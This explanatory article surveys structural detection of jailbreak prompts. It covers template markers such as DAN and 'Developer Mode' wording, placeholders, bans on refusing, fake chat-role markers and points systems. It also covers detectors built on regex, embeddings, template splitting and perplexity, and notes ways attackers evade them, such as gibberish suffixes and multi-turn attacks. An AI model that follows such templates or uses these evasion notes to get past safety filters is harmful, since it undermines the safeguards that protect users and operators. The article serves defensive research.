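# Detecting jailbreak prompts by their structure: template markers, combined features and adaptive attackers

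## Jailbreak templates, payloads and the detector's task

A jailbreak prompt is text meant to make a language model give an answer that its safety training or its operator's rules would normally prevent. Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for working malware or help with a chemical weapon, and often add filters around the model. People have tried to get past these barriers since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some methods require skill or computing power, such as long conversations that move gradually towards the forbidden topic, ciphers, and strings of gibberish found by an optimisation program. Others require neither, because people can copy a block of prose that someone has posted on a forum and add their own request.

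Copied jailbreak prompts look alike, so a defender can search for the features they share. A detector is a program, separate from the model that answers, that labels each prompt as jailbreak or ordinary. Structural detection relies on the prompt's layout, length, stock phrases, labels and brackets, and gives little or no weight to what the user is asking about.

### Template and payload

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, a study of how jailbreak prompts changed over ten months of 2023, write a malicious prompt as

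x = e | p

where e is the exploit, p is the payload, and the bar means that the two strings stand together as one text. The exploit is the wording that gets the model to drop its guard. The payload is the harmful question or instruction. An exploit that works with many payloads is a template.

One example of a jailbreak template is "Dev Mode v2", which on one day in June 2023 was the most popular entry on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on such texts. It tells ChatGPT to ignore its earlier instructions and act as a version of itself in "Developer Mode", then gives some invented background and ends with the placeholder [INSERT PROMPT HERE]. The user replaces the placeholder with a payload and changes nothing else. Jailbreak prompts made from this template therefore share its recognisable features, even when their payloads differ.

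Some jailbreaks can't be cleanly separated into a template and a payload. Piet and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works with any payload and single-purpose if its author built it around one request. Single-purpose jailbreaks take more effort because they can't be reused for other requests, and the researchers believe that most jailbreaks in real use have been universal. Public collections are more mixed than this suggests. JailbreakHub is a collection that Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites in *Do Anything Now*. Piet and colleagues went through 2,674 distinct prompts from it and excluded 1,036 as single-purpose role-play, mostly long stories meant to draw out explicit content. Only 938 were universal, and just 72 of those already had a payload. People usually post empty templates, but a deployed detector receives them with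 the payload filled in. The researchers therefore gave each empty template its own harmful request, using about 3,900 different requests in all, so that a detector could not score well by memorising payloads.

"Universal" also has a looser sense. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently gets past the safeguards on most of the target questions in one domain. A skilled person can word such a strategy differently each time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, treats breadth as a matter of degree. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the forum's draft scale for cyberattack jailbreaks runs from zero, for a technique that works for only one action, to three, for one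 that works across unrelated kinds of attack without redesign. A broad technique would score high on that scale even if its prompts shared no text, but a structural detector would then have very little to match.

### Why people reuse templates

Jailbreak templates are attractive because one text can be used for many requests, and the user need not understand why it works. The best direct evidence of this reuse comes from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which offered free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for permission to publish the conversations, and collected about a million. Many of the jailbreak prompts were exact copies of texts circulating online, and the seven most prominent appeared 9,845 times in total. "Do Anything Now", or DAN, in which ChatGPT has to play a character free of all rules, accounted for 2,337 of these, from 531 users.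 Another, written for erotica, appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, an average of about 18 uses each. Reuse therefore includes both strangers sharing a text and one person using the same text repeatedly.

Shen and colleagues counted 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 803 accounts over the year to December 2023. Nearly four in five of the accounts shared only one prompt, while 28 kept refining theirs for over 100 days. When the researchers grouped the prompts by similarity of wording, most groups were small and short-lived, averaging two accounts, two sources and 42 days. The 11 largest averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people share and adapt the prompts that work and abandon the rest. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

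*JailbreakLens* (2024) describes a case study in which an expert combined several templates with several questions on GPT-3.5 and noticed that the outcome usually depended more on the template than on the question. This is one person's observation on an old model, but if it holds more widely, a good template is useful whatever its user wants to ask. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* notes that some people who find a new jailbreak hoard it, so public collections will miss some of the good templates.

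### Where the detector sits and what a flag does

The simplest place for a detector is in front of the model, where it examines only the prompt and can stop an attack before the model responds. Piet and colleagues give a practical reason for using a separate program there. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training often lags months behind the newest jailbreaks, while a small classifier can be trained on new examples every week.

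A detector that runs after the model, or alongside it as it writes, can also use the response. Anthropic's earlier system checked prompts and responses separately. Attackers got past it by having the model answer in a code that only the prompt explained, so that the response looked innocent by itself. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two checks with an "exchange classifier", which assesses the prompt first and then each part of the response in light of the prompt. In tests with people trying to break the system, serious breaches fell from 13 in 695,000 queries to 2 in 226,000, which roughly halved the rate, though the counts are small.

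Detection can also run after the model has answered, which is too late to block the answer but leaves time for slower methods. Anthropic lists such offline monitoring among its safeguards for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. One slower method, which Piet and colleagues call active monitoring, starts from prompts that have already drawn a harmful response. A language model removes the payload, and the program substitutes ten other harmful requests in turn. If the answers cover at least five different kinds of harm, the template counts as a jailbreak. Structural detection needs only the prompt, so it can run before the prompt reaches the model or later on stored logs.

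The operator decides separately what to do with a flagged prompt. It can refuse the request, send the exchange to a slower and more accurate check, or let the answer through and make a record. Microsoft's customers can set its jailbreak detector to annotate a prompt, block it, or both, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*. Each result has separate values for "detected" and "filtered". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a softer form of refusal. When the classifiers on Fable 5 block a request, the system tells the user and hands the request to an older model.

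### Error rates and the base rate

The choice of action matters because detectors make mistakes, and ordinary prompts vastly outnumber jailbreaks. Two of the usual measures concern the detector alone. Its true-positive rate is the share of jailbreak prompts that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of ordinary prompts that it flags by mistake. An operator who looks at a list of flagged prompts wants to know something else, namely how many of them really are jailbreaks. That share is the precision, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all incoming prompts that are jailbreaks:

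precision = (base rate × true-positive rate) ÷ (base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, 100,000 prompts will include 100 jailbreaks. A detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% will flag 90 of them, along with 999 of the 99,900 ordinary prompts. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags are correct, so its precision is about 8%. Catching every jailbreak would raise this only to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%, which is why Piet and colleagues judge their detectors by how many jailbreaks they catch at false-positive rates that low.

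How rare jailbreaks are in practice is hard to pin down. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, labelled 10,166 prompts that users had sent to a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna in spring 2023, and found jailbreaks in 1.75%. Piet and colleagues found 54 in about 19,700 prompts from WildChat, or 0.27%. Their figure is probably too low, because they checked by hand only the 1,200 prompts that had led a test model to a toxic answer. Put the same detector into each setting and the precision comes out very differently:

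| Setting | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.1% | 8% |
| WildChat prompts that Piet and colleagues checked | 0.27% | 20% |
| Vicuna demo, Lin and colleagues | 1.75% | 62% |
| The finished benchmark of Piet and colleagues | 16.6% | 95% |

Precision, in the last row, can be misleading. A benchmark needs many jailbreaks to test a detector, so they make up a far larger share of its prompts than of real traffic. Precision on a benchmark is therefore almost useless for predicting precision in service. The true-positive and false-positive rates carry over better, provided the benchmark's prompts resemble real ones.

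Low precision does much less harm when a flag triggers a second check instead of a refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* uses a two-stage design for this reason. The first check uses little compute and can produce more false positives because it never refuses an exchange by itself. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, meaning it did not act on its results. The first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, or roughly one in every 110 exchanges the first stage flagged.

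Operators sometimes accept false refusals on purpose. For Fable 5, Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, as a margin of safety around the dangerous ones. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much damage one missed jailbreak could do, which error rates don't measure.

### Harmful, built like a jailbreak, or successful

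All of these measures depend on an agreed definition of a jailbreak prompt, but in practice people conflate three questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the prompt is built like a jailbreak, and whether it would succeed.

Some harmful prompts contain no jailbreak, and Piet and colleagues needed a separate category for them when they sorted JailbreakHub. Other prompts, including some that their active monitoring missed, put a genuine jailbreak template around a harmless or barely harmful question. Lin and colleagues labelled toxicity and jailbreaking separately and found toxic content in 7.10% of prompts, about four times the share of jailbreaks. They also found that a classifier that detects one well may not detect the other. A classifier they trained on six older datasets together recognised 37% of the toxic prompts but only 5% of the jailbreaks. One exception was a classifier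 trained only on ToxiGen, one of the six datasets, which caught 80% of the jailbreaks, though four out of five of its toxicity flags were wrong.

Whether a jailbreak prompt succeeds is a separate question, because success depends on the model as much as on the prompt. In WildChat, the DAN prompt drew a toxic response about 16% of the time and the most successful of the seven templates did so 71% of the time, although all seven were unmistakable jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the research organisation FAR.AI ran identical attacks on four frontier models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks on the two weakest and none on the two strongest. People disagree about whether a jailbreak succeeded even when they can see both the prompt and the response. Soon after the launch of Fable 5, a hacker announced a jailbreak of it, and Anthropic replied that the jailbreak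 was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

Structural detection concerns only how a prompt is built. Meta's small detector, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, uses nearly the same criterion. It labels a prompt malicious if the prompt explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the content is harmful or the attack is likely to work. By that standard, a detector is right to flag a DAN prompt even if the model refuses it, and right to pass a plainly worded question about making a bomb, which a filter for harmful content has to handle.

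Test data often blur this distinction. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes how merging the two ToxicChat labels into a single verdict of safe or unsafe makes the labels and the detector disagree, especially over jailbreak attempts that the model refused. The same detector can score very differently depending on what it is asked to detect. At a false-positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful output, but 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts.

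## Placeholders, annotations and other marks of a template

A marker is a specific string or layout that occurs more often in jailbreak prompts than in ordinary ones. A feature is any property of a prompt that a detector can measure, including markers and quantities such as length.

Most published descriptions of these features are based on prompts from 2023, mainly from the collection by Shen and colleagues. It contains 15,140 prompts, of which 1,405 (about 9%) are jailbreak prompts, which the researchers identified largely by users' tags. To find families of related texts, they compared each pair of jailbreak prompts by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another. They linked pairs with a similarity above 0.5, and a clustering algorithm divided the resulting network into 131 groups. For each of the 11 groups with at least nine prompts, they identified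 words that were frequent in that group and rare in the others. The table shows five of these groups, with length given in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

| Group | What its prompts do | Some typical keywords | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Use the original DAN text or a close variant | dan, anything, character, tokens | 426 |
| Advanced | Combine "Developer Mode" with several other tactics | developer mode, mode enabled | 934 |
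| Opposite | Set up two roles, the second contradicting the first | second way, betterdan | 454 |
| Guidelines | Replace the company's rules with a new set | guidelines, persongpt, antigpt | 496 |
| Anarchy | Ask for unethical or amoral answers | anarchy, alphabreak, unethical | 328 |

Some of these keywords are more useful to a detector than others. "Betterdan", "antigpt" and "alphabreak" are character names, which anyone can change without affecting how the template works. "Second way" and "developer mode" are part of the trick itself, so removing them requires rewriting more of the text.

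### Placeholders and blanks

The best-known placeholder is [INSERT PROMPT HERE], which appears in "Dev Mode v2" and is the usual one on JailbreakChat. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) took 78 prompts from that site and defined a jailbreak prompt as a general template that becomes a "jailbreak question" only when someone fills it in. Templates written for automated experiments often use placeholders that a program can easily find and replace. One template in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) has the word "question" inside three pairs of curly braces.

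The placeholder is a limited marker because users normally replace it before they send the prompt. A search for the literal text will therefore find templates that people share, prompts that someone pasted without filling in, and automated runs in which the substitution failed, but it will miss most properly prepared prompts.

The text around a placeholder is more useful for detection than the placeholder itself because it remains after the placeholder is filled. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the placeholder is in a line spoken by a villain called Dr. AI. Filling it leaves the scene-setting, the speaker's name and the words leading up to it unchanged, along with a question mark that now ends a sentence that began as a statement.

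Research data can make placeholders look more regular than they are. Piet and colleagues dropped any JailbreakChat prompt that lacked the standard placeholder. To make the two sources match, they also added the placeholder, with a short connecting phrase, to the end of each empty template from JailbreakHub. A detector trained on this data could learn to recognise a connecting phrase that no attacker wrote.

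### Annotation patterns

"Annotation pattern" has no settled technical meaning. In papers on jailbreaks, "annotation" usually refers to the labels researchers attach to prompts when they build a dataset. Here, an annotation pattern is text inside a prompt that labels or comments on other text. Researchers have no agreed name for such text, and many don't treat even its most distinctive forms as a category. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) examines 29 published schemes for classifying attacks on language models and finds that only eight have a category for text that imitates the format of a trusted source.

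Some templates ask the model to answer every question twice, first as usual and then as a character without restrictions, with a label before each answer. The "Opposite" group uses this layout. A harmless equivalent would be a request for one explanation under "[Teacher]" and another under "[Pirate]". *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (Jiang et al., 2024) also reports the pattern in chat logs, listing it as a contrast between a good bot and a bad one.

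Speaker names are labels placed before each line, as in a play, with a name followed by a colon. They can appear in the prompt itself, like "Dr. AI:", or in an instruction to begin every answer with a name. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) gives an example from the collection by Liu and colleagues in which a character called Kevin must begin every answer with "KEVIN". The payload follows the label "QUESTION:". Both labels remain after the user fills the gap. Some of the prompts that Jiang and colleagues studied turn the whole request into a dialogue or script.

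An output tag is a string that the model's answer must contain, such as "[Answer]" or "[Summary]". It often comes with an instruction never to change the format. Programmers use output tags constantly, because software can process an answer more easily when tags mark where each part begins.

Imitation chat-role markers are harder to explain innocently. A chat service passes the whole conversation to the model as one text, with special markers showing where the operator's instructions, the user's message and the model's reply begin. A user can type imitations of these markers to make part of a message appear to come from the operator or the model. Damianakis and Psounis group these imitations with related fakes, such as invented conversation turns and invented results from software tools. They found at least one of these fakes in 35% of 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks, and in 76% of 4,000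 templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant.

Those percentages are for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, but posing as a trusted source is especially useful to an attacker whose text reaches the model inside an email, so the percentages may be lower for jailbreak prompts.

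The last annotation pattern is a note to the person copying the template, such as "(copy everything below this line)". Piet and colleagues used a separate category, "metadata", for JailbreakHub entries that contained instructions to the user. Such a note doesn't help the attack and, like the placeholder, reaches a detector only when someone copies the template carelessly.

### Stock phrases and rules about the answer

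Many templates end by asking the model to confirm that it has understood. Piet and colleagues found that the phrase "if you have understood" appears near the end of many popular universal jailbreaks. Someone writing a reusable template doesn't know what the user will ask, so they need a general way to lead into the payload, and this request provides one.

Their search for such phrases gives a rough idea of how well wording alone can identify universal jailbreaks. After removing the single-purpose role-play prompts, they searched the remaining 1,638 JailbreakHub prompts for a few key phrases. They read the 318 matches and confirmed 223 as universal jailbreaks. About three in ten matches were wrong, even though every prompt in the pool already had a jailbreak label. The search also missed 715 universal jailbreaks that they later found by hand, roughly three quarters of the total. They chose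 the phrases to speed up sorting, and a longer list would presumably have found more.

Jailbreak templates also commonly include rules about the form of the answer. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish between a forced format, which fixes the layout or length of the response, and refusal suppression, which forbids the model from declining or asking for clarification. They classify a prompt as refusal suppression only if it simply forbids a refusal, and as persuasion if it argues that the model has no reason to refuse.

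A template that bans refusals often quotes the apologies it forbids, so the prompt itself can contain the wording of a refusal. One prompt in the collection by Shen and colleagues introduces an AI called Anarchy whose responses never contain "I'm sorry" or "I apologize". In *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts*, Kim, Na and Choi (2025) had a model rewrite jailbreak templates and searched its output for "sorry", "apologize" and "unable" to detect refusals. Some of the templates already contained those words, so the researchers had to check the doubtful cases by hand.

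Some templates add a points system. In a typical DAN prompt, the character starts with ten imaginary tokens (unrelated to the tokens used to measure length), loses five for each refusal and gains five for each answer. Capital letters can serve a similar purpose. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who use upper case or other visual cues to imitate the style of an urgent command.

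Rules of this kind rarely appear alone. Damianakis and Psounis found constraints on the response in 391 of their prompt injection benchmark templates, about 8%, and only three of these used no other class of technique. The result makes sense for jailbreaks too, because a ban on refusing is of little use without a request or a role to go with it.

### Length

A template has to fit its story, rules and examples around the payload, so it tends to be long. The jailbreak prompts collected by Shen and colleagues averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times the length of the regular prompts, which therefore averaged about 370. The jailbreak prompts also grew longer over 2023. Averages for the 11 main groups ranged from 328 tokens for "Anarchy", which is shorter than the regular prompts, to 1,122. The regular prompts were texts that people had chosen to share, many of them elaborate role-plays, so the comparison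 is a poor guide to how jailbreak prompts differ in length from everyday questions to a chatbot.

The difference is weaker in chat logs. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed a sample of about 104,000 of the 2.2 million conversations they assembled for *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. Length separated successful jailbreaks from normal conversations better than any other property they measured, but the effect was small. Cliff's delta was 0.20, which means that, ignoring ties, a randomly chosen user message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than one from a normal conversation about 60% of the time. Vocabulary was slightly more repetitive in the jailbreaks, and most other differences were negligible.

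Creo and colleagues counted any conversation as a jailbreak if both the user's text and the model's reply scored as toxic. That includes many short, crude requests that use no template, so the study is limited evidence about templates and doesn't contradict the finding that copied templates are long. Their result is still a good reason not to treat length as a sign of harmful use in general.

### How many tactics one prompt contains

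The best count of tactics per jailbreak prompt is from Jiang and colleagues, who found an average of 6.26. They took single messages from two large sets of chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, in which a moderation program had flagged the prompt or the reply. They kept the 16,854 prompts that got a harmful answer from a model with only light safety training. After reading about 200 of these, they defined 35 jailbreak tactics, then used GPT-4 to search the whole set for those tactics and for new ones. The search found 105,438 instances.

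A sample of 666 prompts from the corpus of Shen and colleagues averaged 6.57 tactics each. Attacks generated by three automated methods averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, and prompts from three public safety-training datasets averaged about two. People trying to jailbreak a chatbot evidently combine more tactics than those datasets suggest.

Only some tactics leave a visible marker, such as a compulsory output format, a pair of contrasting bots or a ban on apologies. Others, such as asking politely or adding irrelevant detail, leave no string to search for. GPT-4 was also instructed to be exhaustive, which may have raised the count. Damianakis and Psounis used a fixed list of 34 techniques and found a median of three per benchmark template. That doesn't show that injections are simpler, because the two teams divided the techniques up differently.

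The earlier study by Liu and colleagues shows the same mixing in a set of 78 prompts. Of these, 97% used some kind of pretence, 18% claimed special privileges for the model and 6% disguised the request as another task, such as translation. The shares add up to more than 100% because a prompt could belong to several categories.

### Fixed, embedded and dynamic templates

How many of these marks a detector can find depends on how the payload is put into the template. Kim and colleagues distinguish three types of template. A fixed template is constant text with one slot for the payload. An embedded template is an existing template that a language model has rewritten to spread the harmful request through several parts of it, while keeping the overall structure. A dynamic template has no constant text, because a language model or a set of rules produces a new setting for each request. Jiang and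 colleagues' system is dynamic, since it picks a few tactics and has a model rewrite a plain request around them.

Kim and colleagues measured how much of the original text remains after embedding, using 20 templates and 22 harmful requests. In the final version of their method, the original and rewritten prompts shared 88% of their combined distinct words. Similarity by edit distance averaged 0.76. If the two teams' measures are comparable, this average is well above the 0.5 at which Shen and colleagues linked two prompts, so most embedded versions would probably still fall into the same group as their original.

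They didn't track individual marks, but the definitions imply roughly the following:

| Mark | Fixed | Embedded | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | Present only until someone fills it | Normally gone | Not needed |
| Labels, names and tags | Kept exactly | Mostly kept, some reworded | Present only if the generator writes them |
| Stock phrases | Kept exactly | Mostly kept | Unlikely to recur word for word |
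| Rules about the answer | Kept exactly | Mostly kept | May recur in new words |
| Length | Template plus payload | Close to the original | Varies |

An exact search is therefore a reasonable way to find fixed templates, but a search for embedded ones needs to allow small changes. For dynamic templates, a detector has to recognise the tactic however it is worded, which is much closer to judging meaning than structure.

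### Do current prompts still look like this?

Newer research still relies heavily on older prompt collections. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, from October 2025, trains and tests partly on the 2023 collections of Shen and Liu, although it adds categories for newer prompts, including some that give the model a moral argument for breaking its rules. Kim and colleagues took their fixed templates from Liu's 78. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) introduces JailbreakDB, a collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. Some of those sources are attack methods and others are older datasets, so the collection's size is weak evidence of what people now type into chatbots.

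Some evidence suggests that attackers don't need a recognisable template. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack a small Italian model and collected 1,364 conversations, which averaged almost three adversarial messages each. When an attack is spread over several messages, each one may contain very few template marks. This was a classroom exercise against a weak model, but a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable in 2026 poses a similar problem for detection. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted an account that attributes the jailbreak's success to the use of "defensive requests", or requests for help in securing code. Such prompts may have no unusual structure.

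Reusable templates haven't disappeared either. The LessWrong post *from safety research prompt to cross model universal* describes universal templates as an unsolved problem and reports one that combines techniques already in the literature, without publishing the text. None of these newer works counted how often placeholders, parallel labels or stock phrases appear in prompts that people sent to chatbots in 2025 or 2026. The catalogue of marks is therefore well documented for 2023 and early 2024, but its coverage of current traffic is uncertain.

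### A form letter with the same marks

Age is not the only problem. Suppose a furniture shop gives its staff a 600-word prompt for answering complaints. A note at the top reads "(copy everything below this line)". The prompt asks the model to write as "Rosa from customer care" and produce two drafts, labelled "[Formal]" and "[Friendly]". Each draft must begin "Dear [CUSTOMER NAME]" and never include the words "we apologise", which the shop's lawyers regard as an admission of fault. The prompt ends with "If you have understood, answer this complaint: [PASTE COMPLAINT HERE]".

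This harmless prompt has placeholders, a persona, labels for parallel answers, a note to the copier, a ban on apologising, a stock closing phrase and considerable length. It is also a template, since staff reuse it with a different complaint each time. It contains no claim that the model is free of its usual rules, no penalty for refusing and no text disguised as the operator's instructions. The ban on apologising applies to what the shop tells its customers, but a program that only looks for "never" near "apologise" can't distinguish it from a ban on refusing. It would also need to take account of the rule's purpose.

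Safety researchers produce even more awkward cases. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write test questions from a form with the blanks [SCENARIO] and [DESCRIPTION]. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 extract the harmful request from each jailbreak prompt they had collected, using instructions that ended in [INSERT JAILBREAKING PROMPT]. Once they filled that blank, their prompt contained a complete jailbreak template, including all its marks, as material for analysis.

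## How detectors find a single structural feature

The most direct way to find a marker is to search the prompt for its text. Other methods compare the prompt with known templates, measure how predictable its wording is, or train a classifier on labelled examples. The methods that best detect reworded templates usually make it hardest to explain why a prompt was flagged.

### Exact strings and regular expressions

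A string search matches exact characters, so a program usually normalises the text first by removing differences that a human reader would ignore. It converts capitals to lower case, reduces each run of spaces and line breaks to one space, and replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets with ordinary ones. But lower-casing also removes the capitals that some templates use for emphasis, and stripping punctuation removes the brackets and colons around placeholders and speaker names. A detector that uses those features has to measure them on the original text.

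A regular expression is a pattern that matches a family of strings. For example,

`if you('ve| have)? understood`

matches "if you understood", "if you've understood" and "if you have understood". The output is a yes or no, together with the matching words and their position, so a reviewer can see at once what caused the flag.

The precision of such a pattern depends heavily on how common jailbreaks are among the prompts it is run on. The key phrases that Piet and colleagues used on JailbreakHub had a precision of 70%, but 938 of the 1,638 prompts in that pool were universal jailbreaks, so a random pick would have been right 57% of the time. The phrases matched 24% of the universal jailbreaks and 14% of the other prompts.

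If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, those two rates would give a precision of about 0.2%. The real figure would probably be higher, because all the wrong matches came from forum posts already labeled as jailbreaks, and everyday questions presumably contain the phrases less often. Piet and colleagues had no reason to measure how often. To keep the precision at 70%, the phrases would have to appear in at most about one in 10,000 ordinary prompts. Searching for a whole sentence from the DAN prompt would easily meet that standard, but it would miss every template that lacks the sentence.

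Writing patterns by hand is slow, so Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, had a language model write them. They started from a few examples of each of six attack strategies and generated about 1,000 variants per strategy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote a regular expression for each example and variant. A program rejected the expression if it was invalid, ran too slowly, failed to match the jailbreak or matched a known harmless prompt. The model had up to five attempts to write one that passed.

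Patterns based on one example of each strategy cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind more than 15-fold. They did much worse on altered versions of the strategies, such as a request in a different code. A language model fine-tuned to classify prompts also lost accuracy on these versions, but far less.

String searches also fail when the words are readable but written with unexpected characters. A substitution table can undo simple swaps of digits for letters, but it can't decode a sentence drawn as a picture out of punctuation marks. Other filters often miss these pictures too. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent comparison of current safety filters, tested 19 systems on them, including general-purpose language models acting as filters. The median system caught 11.6% of the pictures.

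### Near-duplicates of known templates

A near-duplicate search compares the incoming prompt with a library of known templates, and its output is the closest match and a similarity score. One way to score similarity is by edit distance, which Shen and colleagues used to group jailbreak prompts. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1:

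similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

Suppose a template is 2,000 characters long and a user adds a 200-character payload. The edit distance is about 200 and the longer text has 2,200 characters, so the similarity is about 0.91. Changing a character's name or a few words would barely lower it. If the user instead adds a 3,000-character document, the similarity falls to 0.40, below the threshold of 0.5 that Shen and colleagues used, even though every word of the template is still there. Edit distance is also slow to compute on long texts, because the time grows with the product of the two lengths and the program must repeat the comparison for each stored template.

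Sentence embeddings are faster to compare. An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and the model's training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The detector stores one list for each known prompt, computes one for the incoming prompt, and looks for the nearest, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists. The numerator multiplies their matching numbers and adds up the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the lists' overall size.

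Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) tested this approach at NVIDIA in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*. They combined three datasets into 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks, and held back a fifth for testing. A detector that gave each prompt the label of its nearest neighbour caught 88% of the jailbreaks, with a false-positive rate of 3.1%. Averaging the ten nearest neighbours was slightly worse on both measures.

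Detectors often confuse jailbreaks with harmless role-play. When Shen and colleagues plotted the embeddings of their whole collection, most jailbreak prompts lay close to ordinary prompts about games and stories, because both ask ChatGPT to play a character. Long prompts can also be a problem. Two of the four embedding models that Galinkin and Sablotny tried accept at most 512 tokens, while the jailbreak prompts of Shen and colleagues averaged 555. With these models, the end of many templates, where the payload often appears, would not affect the result unless the program split the prompt into pieces.

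Recent systems still use this kind of search. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 1.6% on harmless prompts and attributes most errors to cautious matching against stored examples. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares prompts with learned prototypes, reference points that represent groups of examples. Its method needed 66% to 75% fewer labelled examples than a classifier using the same embeddings, because it has no separate classifier to train.

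A reviewer can learn little from the similarity score alone, but can read the matching prompt. *JailbreakHunter* (2024), a tool for finding jailbreaks in large sets of chat logs, lists the most similar known jailbreak prompts beside the prompt under review and highlights the words they share.

### Splitting a prompt into template and payload

A long payload matters much less if the detector can remove it before making the comparison. As part of their active monitoring, Piet and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to do this. They show it a few worked examples, then give it the suspicious prompt and ask for both a version with a placeholder in place of the payload and a copy of the payload. If one answer is wrong, the program can often recover the template from the other. The split was correct 95% of the time.

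Once the payload is separated from the template, each part can get a more suitable check. A near-duplicate search can compare the bare template with its library, and a content filter can assess the request without the story around it. Piet and colleagues mention an earlier system, RePD, that assesses the request on its own.

The 95% figure applies to prompts that had already drawn a harmful answer, so it doesn't show what the model would do with ordinary prompts, most of which have no template to extract. Single-purpose jailbreaks are also a problem because the harmful request runs throughout the text. If the program swaps in a new payload, the target model often still answers the original request.

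The method works less well when part of the prompt is nonsense. Piet and colleagues tested active monitoring on two automated attacks that weren't in their dataset. Among prompts that had produced harmful output, it caught 79% from one attack and 51% from the other, compared with 95.9% for the human-written jailbreaks. They attribute the misses to the splitting step, which couldn't determine where the nonsense belonged.

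A language model can also name the type of template without extracting it. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) instructs a model to classify the "structural wrapper" of a request and ignore its topic. The model answers with one of the known labels, or with "benign" or "other". If it answers "other" and the response to the request turns out to be unsafe, a second model writes a new rule and label. A reviewer can check a label against the prompt more easily than a bare score.

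However, any language model that reads the prompt may obey instructions inside it. Peng and colleagues found that one of their attacks got past a guard model if the text included a statement that it was safe.

### Perplexity

Perplexity is a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, and computing it requires no library of known attacks. The model reads the text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text X of n tokens,

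perplexity(X) = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability of token xᵢ given the earlier ones, and Σ adds up the logarithms for all n tokens. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. The detector flags the text if the number is above a threshold.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested perplexity-based detection on GCG, an optimisation program that searches for a string of tokens to append to a harmful request. This suffix usually looks like gibberish, so its perplexity is very high.

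Averaging over a long prompt can hide a short suffix. If 200 tokens of normal prose with a perplexity of 20 are followed by 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 8,100, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 35, because the formula averages logarithms. The windowed version avoids this by dividing the prompt into short stretches, computing the perplexity of each, and flagging the prompt if any stretch exceeds the threshold. In this example, the last stretch would score 8,100. Jain and colleagues used windows of 10 tokens.

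Jain and colleagues set each threshold at the highest perplexity found in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that none of those requests would trigger the filter. The windowed filter then caught every GCG prompt on all five models they tested, and the ordinary filter missed 1% on one model. On normal instructions from another dataset, the ordinary filter wrongly flagged 6% on average and the windowed filter 9%, with a high of 16% for one model. They concluded that rejecting about one harmless request in ten would be unacceptable, but that a high perplexity could reasonably trigger a further check.

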